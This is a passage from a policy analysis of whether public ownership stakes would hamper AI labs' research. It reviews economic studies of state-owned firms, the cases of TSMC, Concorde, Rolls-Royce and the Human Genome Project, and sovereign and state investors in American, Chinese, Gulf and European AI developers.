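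In the same version, patents from majority state-owned companies received more citations than patents from private companies. Bortolotti and colleagues suggested that majority state-owned companies do more basic science, which other inventors build on but which earns the company little. They also found more clean energy and climate technology patents at companies with a state stake, though a small group of research-intensive manufacturers accounted for this.

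The 2022 version leaves out the share-price test and the clean-energy result. It reports that patents from companies with a state stake are about as good as private companies' patents, measured by citations, and concludes more harshly that state shareholding is an ineffective way to promote innovation. The 2019 version says the higher citation count for majority-owned companies was not robust. Both versions report the same findings on spending and the number of patents. They differ mainly on whether the public got something for its money that shareholders didn't, and the evidence for that is too weak to rely on.

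Bortolotti and colleagues mention two other studies of listed companies that found no link between state ownership and research spending, one of 1,088 companies in six European countries in 1996 and one of companies in Asia. The estimate of 43% is therefore at the favourable end of the findings.

### When European governments sold their companies

Privatisation lets researchers compare the same company under different owners. In *Privatization's effects on R&D investments* (2003), Munari and Sobrero studied 35 companies in 11 industries that nine European governments sold, wholly or partly, through share offerings between 1980 and 1997. R&D intensity fell significantly after the sales, even allowing for trends in each industry, but the companies obtained more patents. Patents from after the sales attracted at least as many citations as those from before, so Munari and Sobrero suggest that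 research became more productive. Their earlier working paper, *The Effects of Privatization on R&D Investments and Patent Productivity* (2002), had reported a clearer rise in citations.

The fall in spending is evidence that private owners don't always invest more in research. They may have cut waste, or they may have cut research whose benefits went mostly to others. The Italian electricity company ENEL is an example of the second. Bortolotti and colleagues recount that after its partial privatisation, ENEL announced a shift towards research on generating electricity, where it faced competitors, and away from research on the environment, transmission networks and the efficient use of power.

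The rise in patenting is harder to interpret because a company can get more patents by hiring more patent lawyers, without inventing anything new. Munari and Sobrero had predicted that private owners would take more care to protect their inventions. Governments also often opened an industry to competition around the time they sold the company. The Bell System could fund research by charging customers who had no other supplier, and European telephone and power companies lost that source of funds when they lost their monopolies. The size of the effect varied with how far the industry had been liberalised, so ownership was probably not the only cause.

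### China's much larger experiment

China sold or closed most of its state-owned enterprises from the late 1990s onwards. *Intellectual Property Rights Protection, Ownership, and Innovation* (Fang, Lerner and Wu, 2016; published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2017) examined 898 of these privatisations and measured each company's patent stock, a running total in which patents lose 15% of their weight each year. The average stock rose by about 260%, from 0.416 in the five years before privatisation to 1.495 in the five years after.

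Much of this increase might have happened without any change of ownership. The midpoints of the two periods are six years apart, so growth of 24% a year would account for the whole rise, and applications to China's patent office grew by more than 20% a year in the 2000s. In Fang and colleagues' data, patent stocks also rose at both state-owned and private listed companies, with the private ones overtaking after 2004.

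Their stronger test compares companies that the state sold in different cities. They used surveys of judges, lawyers and executives to identify cities where courts protected patents quickly, cheaply and fairly. Patenting rose much more after privatisation in those cities than in others. Fang and colleagues conclude that private owners innovate more when they expect to keep the gains, which fits Arrow's argument. However, the state sold every company in this test, so it is better evidence about the effect of courts than about the effect of state ownership.

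"Privatisation" here can also mean only a partial sale. Among the listed companies in the sample, the government's average holding fell from 43% to 23%, which left it a substantial minority owner but no longer the largest shareholder. If the rise in patenting was real, many of the companies behind it still had a larger public stake than any OpenAI has suggested.

Harrison, Meyer and colleagues added a comparison with companies the state had never owned in *Can a Tiger Change Its Stripes?* State-owned and privatised companies both performed significantly worse than these, except that privatised companies' productivity grew at least as fast. According to ITIF's account of an early version, which covered 1998 to 2013, privatised companies were 26% more likely to file a patent than companies that were still state-owned, and companies that had always been private were 30% more likely. Privatised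 companies had thus nearly caught up in patenting, though not in profit. They still received favourable loans and subsidies, so some of their patents may result from state support.

### Is there a best size for the state's stake?

Zhou and colleagues measured research output as the share of a company's production made up of new products, which a company can't raise simply by patenting more. They followed 12,288 Chinese manufacturers from 2001 to 2007, leaving out those that the state had privatised. Companies with more state ownership spent more of their revenue on R&D, but each increase in R&D brought a smaller increase in new products than it did at companies with less state ownership.

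These effects oppose each other, so Zhou and colleagues expected a moderate stake to work best, and they found that new-product output was highest when the state owned about 29%. *How State Ownership Affects Corporate R&D* (Fu, Jian and Li, 2021) likewise describes an inverted U, in which research spending rises and then falls as the state's stake grows.

The exact level of state ownership at which results peak is very uncertain. Zhou and colleagues fitted a parabola whose shape depends mostly on the 9,406 companies with no state capital and the 2,235 with majority state ownership. Its peak falls between these groups, where there are only 647 companies with a minority state stake. In this sample, a minority stake brought better results than no stake or a majority stake, but it is impossible to tell whether 10% would have been better than 30%.

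Zhou and colleagues also found that the waste shrank in competitive industries and at companies less than five years old. Even a state-appointed manager has reason to finish useful products when a rival can take the company's customers. This is mildly reassuring about AI labs, which are young and compete fiercely, unless the government protects the lab it owns from competition.

The record of public money in start-ups is more mixed. *Does Governmental Venture Capital Spur Invention and Innovation?* (Bertoni and Tykvova, 2015) examined young European biotechnology companies, which, like AI labs, depend on outside investors long before they have much to sell. Government venture funds had no effect on invention when they invested alone. This result is less worrying for AI labs than it sounds, because a public holder of new shares in a lab would normally invest alongside private funds.

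### Lower profits or wider benefits?

*State Ownership and Firm R&D Performance*, a recent study in the *Journal of Economics & Management Strategy*, compares the market value of patents held by state-owned and other listed companies in China. Patents from state-owned companies were worth less to their owners but did not differ significantly in scientific value. The study attributes the gap mainly to state-owned companies' weaker incentives to seek profit, and less to any lack of ability.

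This fits the 2019 European result surprisingly well, given how different the countries are. The study also infers that state firms' research brings greater benefits to the rest of society. That may be so, but a company could also produce similar science and earn lower profits because it fails to turn good discoveries into products. In that case, the public wouldn't benefit until someone else developed them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to trace who used the inventions and what they gained.

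Lower profit does not necessarily slow research. A lab that published its methods instead of selling access to them would earn less, but it might help its rivals advance, and the field could then move faster. Over a longer period, however, the lab would have less to spend on its next model unless the state made up the difference.

### Why governments own the companies they own

The most serious problem for all these studies is that governments don't assign ownership at random. Bortolotti and colleagues found that European governments tended to hold shares in large, profitable companies. The Chinese government kept big firms and those in strategic industries, and gave up smaller ones. *Ownership and Non-Neutral Technological Change* (2026) points out that China privatised firms selectively, and that both the firms the state sold and those it kept were improving rapidly.

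Selection can make privatisation appear to increase patenting when it has no effect. Suppose a government owns 100 firms with equal numbers of patents. Half of them will double their patents and half will stay the same, whoever owns them. If buyers can spot the promising firms and buy 40 of them and 10 of the others, patents will rise by 80% at the privatised firms and by 20% at the rest.

Fang and colleagues argue that this matters less in China because the government sold companies to make the economy more efficient, and promoted innovation only later. They searched official provincial newspapers and found that mentions of privatisation surged before 2005 and those of innovation after 2011. This timing makes it unlikely that the policy as a whole was a response to patenting, but officials or buyers may still have considered firms' prospects when choosing which to sell or buy.

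When Bortolotti and colleagues paired each company that had a state stake with the two most similar private companies, the R&D advantage of companies with a minority state stake fell from 43% to 31%. They also used changes between left-wing and right-wing governments, which no company could control, as a source of variation in state ownership. This produced an estimate of more than three times as much R&D, which is hard to believe. The method also assumes that left-wing and right-wing governments affect corporate research only by buying or selling shares, but they may well differ on universities, taxes and subsidies too.

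The 2019 version deals with selection better. Governments acquired some stakes by accident. When Britain rescued the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2008, for example, it became the indirect owner of about 1% of a company that ran coffee shops, which it had not chosen for its research. The main results held when Bortolotti and colleagues considered only stakes held indirectly, through institutions the state controlled. This makes selection a less likely explanation, but it raises a different doubt, because it is hard to see why lenders would expect a government to rescue a company in which it indirectly holds only 1%.

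Pooling many studies does not remove the problem, because they can all share the same bias. Tihanyi, Aguilera and colleagues (2019) combined 210 studies from 139 countries in *State Ownership and Political Connections*. They found that state ownership had a small negative effect on financial performance and a much stronger effect on what companies did, including how much they borrowed and how intensively they invested in research. The small financial effect counts against calling state ownership either ruinous or harmless, but it is an average over airlines, banks and steelworks as well as research companies.

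### How much of this applies to an AI lab?

Patents are a poor guide to progress in AI. A lab may keep an important method secret, or publish it without filing for a patent. Patent counts also give a breakthrough the same weight as a minor change to a user interface. Citations help a little, but they take years to accumulate. A public shareholder might also encourage a lab to publish more or patent less, which would change the count even if the research stayed the same.

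The results on spending don't depend on patents, and they don't support the claim that any public stake reduces research. Companies with a small state stake spent at least as much on research as private ones in most of these studies, and European companies spent less after governments sold them. Selection could explain part of the first pattern but hardly any of the second, which comes from following the same companies over time. But none of these companies had to give the state a free share for every share they sold, so the results can't be used to defend the matching rule in the Sanders bill.

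The evidence that state-owned companies get less for their money is also fairly strong, because it includes more than patents. Chinese companies with more state ownership got fewer new products from their R&D, and investors in both China and Europe valued state firms' inventions less. The size of the loss is very uncertain. If a public lab had to spend 40% more for the same result, as the raw European figures suggest, a fixed budget would buy about 29% less research. The loss would probably be smaller with competition and larger with political interference.

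Control seems to matter more than the state's share of the profits. A government with a majority of the votes can move research money to job creation before an election. A government with a few per cent can't readily do that, though its stake can still make it easier for the company to borrow. The Sanders bill would give the public exactly half the votes, held by commissioners whom the president could not dismiss at will, and no company in these studies had an arrangement quite like that. Few of them did research on anything like the scale of an AI lab. The average private company in the European sample spent $16 million a year on R&D, and most reported none.

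## What have state-funded projects achieved at the technical frontier?

Few of the companies in the studies of state ownership attempted work as ambitious as an AI lab's. Four famous projects come closer: the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, the supersonic airliner Concorde, Rolls-Royce's RB211 jet engine and the Human Genome Project. Governments put a lot of money into all four, but did not always own the organisations that did the work or decide what they should build.

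### TSMC: a state investor that paid for its shares

In 1985, Taiwan's government invited Morris Chang, an experienced American chip executive, to help build up the island's semiconductor industry. In 1987, he set up TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design.

TSMC's first funding round raised $48 million, according to the chip analysis firm TechInsights. A state development fund provided 48.3% and the Dutch electronics company Philips 27.5%. The rest came from Taiwanese companies that the government had pressed to invest. Two more rounds in 1988 brought the total to $282 million. TSMC also leased its first factory from the economics ministry and a state-backed research institute.

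The state fund was TSMC's largest shareholder but did not run the company. Philips had considerable influence despite its smaller stake. According to SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, Philips installed the first chief executive, James Dykes, who had worked for its North American business. The state fund later sold most of its holding and now has about 6%. *A Brief History of TSMC Through 2025* (Nenni, 2025) describes TSMC as the world's largest dedicated chip foundry by the end of 2025.

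The state's original 48.3% stake in TSMC is close to the 50% in the Sanders bill, but the fund paid about $23 million for its part of the first round, and TSMC could spend that money on making chips. TSMC also started well behind the frontier. Its first chips had features 2.5 to 3 microns wide, roughly twice the size that leading chipmakers could then make. It took the lead about three decades later, by which time the state was a small shareholder. Its history shows that a large state stake at the start does not necessarily hold a company back, but it is weaker evidence about how such a stake would affect a company already at the frontier.

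### Concorde: a technical success that few airlines wanted

In a treaty of 29 November 1962, Britain and France agreed to build a supersonic airliner. The treaty, reproduced in Heritage Concorde's *1962 Concorde Treaty*, split the work, costs and sales revenue equally between the two countries. A committee of officials would supervise the companies. The treaty had no article on how either country could withdraw.

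The French state owned all of Sud Aviation, one of the two main builders, according to the Science Museum Group's *Sud Aviation*. Three private companies owned the other, the British Aircraft Corporation. It is hard to blame state ownership for what followed, because both builders worked under the same agreement and neither government's share of the bill depended on who owned them.

Officials first expected Concorde's development to cost £150–170 million. By the end of 1973 the estimate was £1,065 million, or £575 million at 1962 prices, according to a British parliamentary answer recorded in Hansard. In real terms, the estimate had risen to about three and a half times the original. In 1969 the government blamed design changes and underestimates of the work. The contract may have encouraged the design changes. According to an account from San José State University, the builders' profit fell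 if they overspent on an agreed design, but when the design changed, their profit was recalculated from the new, higher cost.

Many officials had never believed in Concorde. *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023) uses government archives to trace their advice. In 1962, the Treasury already thought that costs would rise and that Concorde could not compete with slower jets. In 1970, officials told technology minister Geoffrey Rippon that "Concorde is not an economic project" and that cancelling it would save about £150 million. Rippon told the Cabinet that it was too early to judge. Ministers also worried about the survival of the British aircraft industry and about annoying France while Britain was trying to join the European Economic Community.

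Concorde met its technical goal of carrying passengers at twice the speed of sound. The planners had expected to build 150, but only the British and French national airlines bought any, and they paid less than the aircraft cost to make. The economist David Henderson estimated in 1977 that Concorde and a British nuclear reactor programme had together lost the equivalent of £33 billion at 2023 prices.

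Concorde suggests almost the reverse of the usual objection to public ownership, because the state kept paying for ambitious research after private investors would probably have stopped. But in 1970 the Cabinet cancelled the BAC 3-11, a large conventional airliner that it accepted would be good for the industry, partly because Britain could not afford both projects. Kelsey also cites a 1971 study in which most of Concorde's suppliers reported fairly routine work, so the project probably did not advance technology much beyond the aircraft itself.

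### Rolls-Royce and the two engines

In the 1960s, Rolls-Royce was a private company developing engines for two airliners at once. The Olympus 593 was for Concorde, and the RB211 was for the TriStar, built by the American manufacturer Lockheed.

The government supported both, on different terms. For the RB211 it promised £47 million, about 70% of the expected development cost of £65 million. By late 1970 the estimate had reached £135 million, and the government offered another £42 million if independent accountants approved the figures. Early in 1971 Rolls-Royce turned out to need roughly £150 million more. Each engine would cost £110,000 more than Lockheed had agreed to pay, according to a statement to Parliament by the aviation minister, Frederick Corfield (Hansard, 1971). The government refused to provide the extra money, and the company went bankrupt on 4 February.

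Tony Benn, the opposition spokesman, pointed out that the cost of Concorde's engine had risen even more, yet the government had covered the increase. Corfield replied that the RB211 was a commercial contract between two companies. Both engines belonged to Rolls-Royce, a private company, so ownership cannot explain why one project continued and the other bankrupted it. They had different outcomes because the state had promised to cover overruns only on the Concorde engine.

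The government then bought the parts of Rolls-Royce that mattered to the armed forces and airlines. It helped that the company had already gone bankrupt. Corfield explained that nationalising it earlier would have made the state liable for penalties of unknown size under the Lockheed contract. After the bankruptcy, Lockheed had to negotiate a new contract if it wanted the engine.

The government became the company's "sole shareholder, banker, and principal customer", in the words of their memorandum, published in Hansard (1974). Under the memorandum, the board was still to act as far as possible like the board of a private company and earn a commercial return. The government promised to stay out of daily management but expected to be consulted about senior appointments and new lines of business. Politics still affected the company in 1974, when the government required it to cancel contracts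 to maintain aircraft engines for Chile and refused to compensate it.

The RB211 entered service in 1972, and Rolls-Royce developed it into a family of engines that it sold for decades. By 1974, the government expected to spend £142 million on finishing the first version and selling 555 engines, less than the £170 million it had forecast two years earlier. Part of the drop came from changes in the project's financing and accounting.

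In 1987 the government sold Rolls-Royce, which had made a record profit of £120 million the year before. The sale valued the company at £1.36 billion, of which £283 million went into it as new capital. That left about £1.08 billion for the government before expenses. John Smith, who opposed the sale for Labour, told Parliament that the state's share purchases were worth £1.063 billion at 1987 prices (Hansard, *Rolls-Royce*). Taxpayers therefore got back roughly what they had paid for the shares, adjusted for inflation, but earned little or no return for holding them for up to 16 years. The government had also spent £203 million more on one version of the RB211 engine than it had recovered.

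State ownership did not stop Rolls-Royce from doing advanced research. It may not have been necessary, though, because the government could have paid for the engine without buying the company. From 1973, the state also promised to meet the company's debts, which gave Rolls-Royce a security that private engine makers lacked. The government withdrew that promise at privatisation but kept a golden share, which protected a 15% limit on foreign ownership and gave the government a say over large asset sales.

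### The Human Genome Project: public money without shares

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with the aim of reading the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. American government agencies led it, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for much of the British work. Universities, government laboratories and charitable institutes did the sequencing, so there was no company for the state to own shares in.

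The funders of the Human Genome Project set a standard of fewer than one error per 10,000 DNA letters, and from 1996 the large laboratories had to publish new sequences within 24 hours. The project finished in April 2003, two and a half years early. It cost $2.7 billion at 1991 prices, less than the expected $3 billion, according to NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003).

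Some of that speed came from a private rival. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer started Celera, which planned to sequence the genome in three years. By then the public project had sequenced only about 10% of it. Its leaders soon moved the final deadline from 2005 to 2003 and promised an earlier rough draft. They announced that draft in June 2000. Bob Waterston, who ran one of the main sequencing centres, attributed the acceleration to better machines and Celera's announcement (Russo, *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*).

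Extra American money does not seem to explain it. The Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* puts US spending at $304 million in 1998 and $361 million in 2000, a rise of 19%, compared with 25% over the previous two years. The project's leaders instead concentrated more of the money on a few large centres. Celera also benefited from the public project by using many of the resources that public researchers had produced.

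Celera published its draft in 2001 but restricted the use of its data. Drug companies reportedly paid $5–15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project also sequenced it, in 2002 or 2003.

Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, measured how Celera's restrictions affected later research. The restrictions covered 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of these genes, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

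The public project had chosen to sequence some medically important genes first, so the genes left to Celera may already have been less promising. Williams therefore also followed the same genes before and after the restrictions ended, and compared Celera genes released in 2002 with those released in 2003. Earlier publication records did not predict which genes were released first. Research on a gene increased when it became free to use, and scientists still knew less about the effects of the genes released a year later. Overall, the restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20–30%.

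This does not show that science would have been better off without Celera. Williams acknowledges that if the company made everyone sequence faster, that gain could outweigh the loss. The result also may not apply to all private rights over knowledge. Sampat and Williams (2019) found in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later work.

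### What did the successful projects share?

| Project | State money | State ownership | State direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Nearly half of the first funding round | Large minority stake, later mostly sold | Strong at the founding, weak afterwards | Became the largest dedicated chip foundry |
| Concorde | Nearly all development costs | One main builder state-owned, the other private | Strong | Met its technical goal, failed commercially |
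| RB211 after 1971 | Most of the cost of finishing it | Complete until 1987 | Broad aims, with the board in charge | Engine finished, company sold at a profit-making stage |
| Human Genome Project | Most of the cost, with charitable help | No company to own | Strong | Finished early and under budget |

All four projects received state money, so that cannot explain why their results differed. Their results show no clear pattern by ownership either. The genome project and Concorde were both strongly directed, but the genome project succeeded while Concorde failed commercially.

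The three successes had clear technical goals, but so did Concorde. Officials had chosen a goal for Concorde that customers did not value, and ministers would not change it. Sequencing the genome was useful even if nobody could sell the result. AI research has a less clear goal than either project. A lab can measure its models on particular tests, but the tests become too easy as models improve, and there is no agreed threshold for general intelligence. A government that directed this research would have to keep choosing between uncertain approaches.

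Capable managers also helped. Chang knew the chip industry, and Rolls-Royce brought back Stanley Hooker, a veteran engineer, to fix the RB211. However, James Hamilton, the official in charge of Concorde from 1966, was an expert in wing design, and he and a fellow engineer kept supporting the aircraft after other senior officials in their ministry wanted to cancel it. AI labs have plenty of technical talent, but a government that relied on a lab's own experts to judge its projects might likewise be advised to continue projects that other officials would cancel.

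The cases differ more clearly in how much competition they faced. TSMC's customers could buy elsewhere, Rolls-Royce faced two large American engine makers, and the genome project had Celera as a rival. Concorde also had competitors, but only state-owned British and French airlines bought it. A partly state-owned AI lab would also face strong rivals, as long as the government did not shield it from them.

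### How far can four cases go?

These are famous cases, and people usually remember projects because they went very well or very badly. *They Meant Well, Government Project Disasters*, a 2007 book from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, examines six projects, including Concorde. Six projects chosen because they went badly can't show how often government projects fail. Supporters of state-led research tend to choose successes instead, such as the Moon landings.

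Picking projects with different owners and outcomes reduces this problem but does not remove it, because forgotten projects are still missing. Kelsey warns against looking only at successes. Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, much like NASA, had generous funding, an inspiring aim and a lot of independence, but its gas-cooled reactor failed commercially and no foreign country bought one.

Four cases are enough to disprove the claim that state ownership always prevents advanced research, but they cannot show how often it does harm, or how much. Even if money, ownership and direction were each either present or absent, they could combine in eight ways, and four projects could cover at most half of them. The successful projects in which the state held shares also involved large payments into the company, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a stake that a lab donates or hands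 over as a tax.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo Moon programme are even less useful as evidence. The American government wanted each result urgently enough to pay almost whatever it cost, and it was the only customer. Contractors did not need private investors to risk money on the outcome, so neither programme can show whether investors would put less money into a lab after the public took a share.

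## How have AI developers with state owners performed?

Foreign governments already own small stakes in the leading American AI labs, through sovereign wealth funds that bought new shares alongside private investors. In China, local governments have invested in some of the best-known AI start-ups. Abu Dhabi and Switzerland have funded their own models. The developers outside the United States are behind the American leaders, but they also have far fewer chips, and some were never trying to reach the frontier.

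### Gulf and Singaporean money in American labs

Anthropic's funding rounds are the best-documented case. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) describes Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that the company had previously ignored. That changed in September 2025, when the Qatar Investment Authority joined a $13 billion round. Other investors in the round included GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves and calls its stake a "significant investment" (GIC, 2026), and Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Canadian public pension fund, according to its law firm, Goodwin (2025).

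State investors were more prominent in the next two rounds, which Anthropic announced in February (Anthropic, 2026) and May (Anthropic, 2026). Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* lists QIA as another investor in the May round. Temasek is an investment company owned by Singapore's government, and MGX is an Abu Dhabi technology investor. The last column shows the money raised as a share of the company's value after the round.

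| Round | Raised | Company's value afterwards | State and public pension investors | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | GIC, QIA, Ontario Teachers' | 7.1% |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC (joint lead), MGX (co-lead), QIA, Temasek | 7.9% |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | GIC (co-lead), MGX, QIA, Temasek | 6.7% |

By October 2026 GIC had invested more than $4.5 billion and owned about 1% of Anthropic, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November. CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) puts the company's value after the first day of trading at just below $1.8 trillion, so a 1% stake would have been worth almost $18 billion.

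MGX, whose founding partners were the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42, has invested in competing labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports that MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, its fifth follow-on investment in that company, and joined a $20 billion round at xAI. By the close of the first day's trading, MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic alone, which implies that it held at least a little over 1% of the company.

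These stakes are small. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), and GIC's $4.5 billion is about 3% of that. *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports much larger stakes for the company's two big cloud suppliers.

The stakes also carry very little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the founders' company has 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust elects most of the board. Amazon's and Google's shares generally have no votes. If all other shareholders have ordinary voting shares, their 71.6% of the stock carries 49.9% of the votes, so a fund with 1% of the stock has about 0.7% of the votes. GIC therefore holds what the Sanders debate calls a passive minority stake, and the share structure would keep it passive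 even if GIC wanted more control.

American public pension funds also own stakes in AI companies. Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* points out that some of the biggest funds would gain from Anthropic's listing long before Congress or the White House set up any national fund. WWAY's *North Carolina's Anthropic investment could benefit state workers, retirees* (2026) reports on one state's investment.

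The total for AI is much larger, but most of it is not invested in labs. *State Pension Funds Have at Least $578 Billion Riding on Tumbling AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Equable Institute, a pension research nonprofit, that state and local pension funds held between $578 billion and $707 billion in AI-related companies on 30 June 2026, or 9–11% of their assets. Their largest holdings were in Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft. These holdings built up automatically because many funds buy every large listed company in proportion to its market value.

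### Why it matters that these funds paid

Before Anthropic's February round, the existing shareholders owned a company worth $350 billion. Investors then paid $30 billion for 7.9% of the enlarged company, which left the existing shareholders with 92.1% of $380 billion, or $350 billion. Their stake kept its value, and Anthropic gained $30 billion to spend on what it listed as frontier research, products and infrastructure.

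If a government had taken the same 7.9% without paying, Anthropic would have gained no money to spend, and nearly $28 billion of the existing shareholders' $350 billion would have gone to the public.

A lab receives an investor's money only if the shares are new. In 2024 a Mubadala company bought about $500 million of Anthropic stock from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and the money went to FTX's creditors. Anthropic warns in its filing that it will receive nothing from shares that existing holders sell in the public offering. When a pension fund buys Nvidia shares on the stock exchange, Nvidia does not get the money either, although steady demand for its shares makes it cheaper to issue new ones.

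Even money for new shares adds less research than its amount suggests if another investor would have provided it. Bloomberg reported that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic offered in November, so the company could probably have raised almost as much without GIC and MGX, perhaps at a slightly lower price. In July 2025, before the first of these rounds, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a memo to staff that *WIRED* obtained that it would be substantially harder to stay at the frontier without Gulf capital. He may have overstated the need because he had to justify an unpopular decision to his employees, but sovereign money probably mattered more then than it did a year later.

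Labs have plenty to spend money on. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing, and Mowshowitz puts all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. He also calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Anthropic is therefore in better financial shape than critics of the Sanders bill assumed in the summer, but its past earnings fall far short of those commitments.

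Anthropic has since provided a rough test of how a donated stake affects fundraising. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*, report that in October it pledged 5% of its shares, about five times GIC's holding, to a public benefit fund. The pledge brings the company no cash. A month later, Anthropic's listing raised about $81.3 billion, the most on record, according to Chong (2026), in *‘IPO and beyond’*. The new investors knew about the pledge and could allow for it in the price they paid, so the existing shareholders bore the cost, as the theory predicts for a single transfer. The one-off gift did not stop Anthropic from raising a very large sum, but nobody knows what the listing would have raised without it, and a charitable fund may worry investors less than a government would.

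### Chinese labs with and without state investors

China allows a closer comparison because its labs, with or without state shareholders, work under the same government and face the same American limits on chip sales.

DeepSeek, the best-known private example, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also started. DeepSeek had no outside investors when it released its V3 and R1 models around the start of 2025. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, raised money mainly from technology companies such as Alibaba and from venture funds.

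Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, began at Tsinghua University in Beijing and took money from private and public investors. In 2025, investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai invested about 2.8 billion yuan ($390 million) in it. Singapore's GIC has invested more than eleven times that amount in Anthropic. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised about $560 million more.

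Zhipu, which has state shareholders, has kept up with its private Chinese rivals. In February 2026 its GLM-5 model ranked first among models with freely downloadable weights on the index of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, ahead of the latest models from Moonshot and DeepSeek. The lead among Chinese labs changes every few months, so this ranking is evidence that Zhipu is one of the top Chinese labs, but not that state money made it the best. All of these labs trail the American leaders. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been about seven months behind on average since 2023.

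State control has a weaker record. China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company, announced in 2024 that it had used only Chinese chips to train a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. The model never ranked with those of DeepSeek or Alibaba. But the chips were a handicap, since they were slower and harder to program than Nvidia's.

The Chinese state also holds "special management shares", which are in effect golden shares, in some internet companies. These are usually 1% of a subsidiary that holds important licences, and they give the state a say over content and often a board seat. In 2021 a state-backed company paid about 2 million yuan, roughly $300,000, for 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. The state has similar holdings in subsidiaries of Weibo and Alibaba.

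ByteDance and Alibaba have continued to spend heavily on AI. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years, and its Qwen models are among the most widely used open models. Giving the state a board seat has evidently not left either company short of research money. However, the state holds these shares mainly to control what the companies publish, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a public director whose task is to restrain research.

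Shareholding is also a poor measure of the Chinese government's influence. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training runs kept failing, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training, and the model came out late. If the report is right, the state slowed research at a lab in which it owned no shares. A comparison of "state" and "private" Chinese labs may therefore find little difference partly because officials can pressure both.

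### The UAE and Europe

Abu Dhabi's government funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models. In 2023 a Falcon model briefly topped a popular ranking of open models. The institute then released the much larger Falcon 180B, but has since concentrated on small models that run on cheap hardware. In 2025 the emirate's AI university, MBZUAI, built its K2 Think reasoning model on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Neither institution competes with the leading American or Chinese labs.

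The same government's investors have been far more successful as minority shareholders in other people's labs. MGX's first fund closed with $49 billion of commitments, so lack of money doesn't explain why Abu Dhabi has no frontier lab of its own. Abu Dhabi may have judged that it could not hire enough of the right researchers, or that the United States would not license enough chips for a rival to American labs. It may also have decided that buying into three leading labs was less risky than building its own. Only the first two explanations would be evidence about how hard it is for a state to run such a lab.

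Switzerland's Apertus is a more fully public project. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and trained it on the centre's supercomputer. They published the model, its training data and their methods. The data covers more than a thousand languages and excludes websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. The team reported results close to the best among fully open models, which the leading labs don't release. For general use, Apertus was well behind the best commercial models of the time.

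France has mixed the two approaches. Its state investment bank, Bpifrance, owns a small stake in Mistral, a private company and Europe's best-known AI lab. Varghese reports that Bpifrance, MGX and Mistral plan a venture with up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France, to which Mistral will have priority access. Mistral still trails the leading American and Chinese labs, but that much computing power would remove one of the main reasons.

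### Chips or owners?

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers found that about 75% of the computing power it counted was in the United States and 15% was in China. The survey covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers, so the true shares could be quite different. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

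The gap between individual companies can be even wider. Anthropic's $417 billion of future leases is about eight times Alibaba's three-year budget, although the two figures cover different periods and Alibaba's includes ordinary cloud computing. In May, Anthropic announced agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom for up to 10 gigawatts of capacity. The Swiss supercomputer that trained Apertus draws about 7 megawatts, less than a thousandth of that. The Swiss universities could not have matched a leading American lab with a machine that size under any owner.

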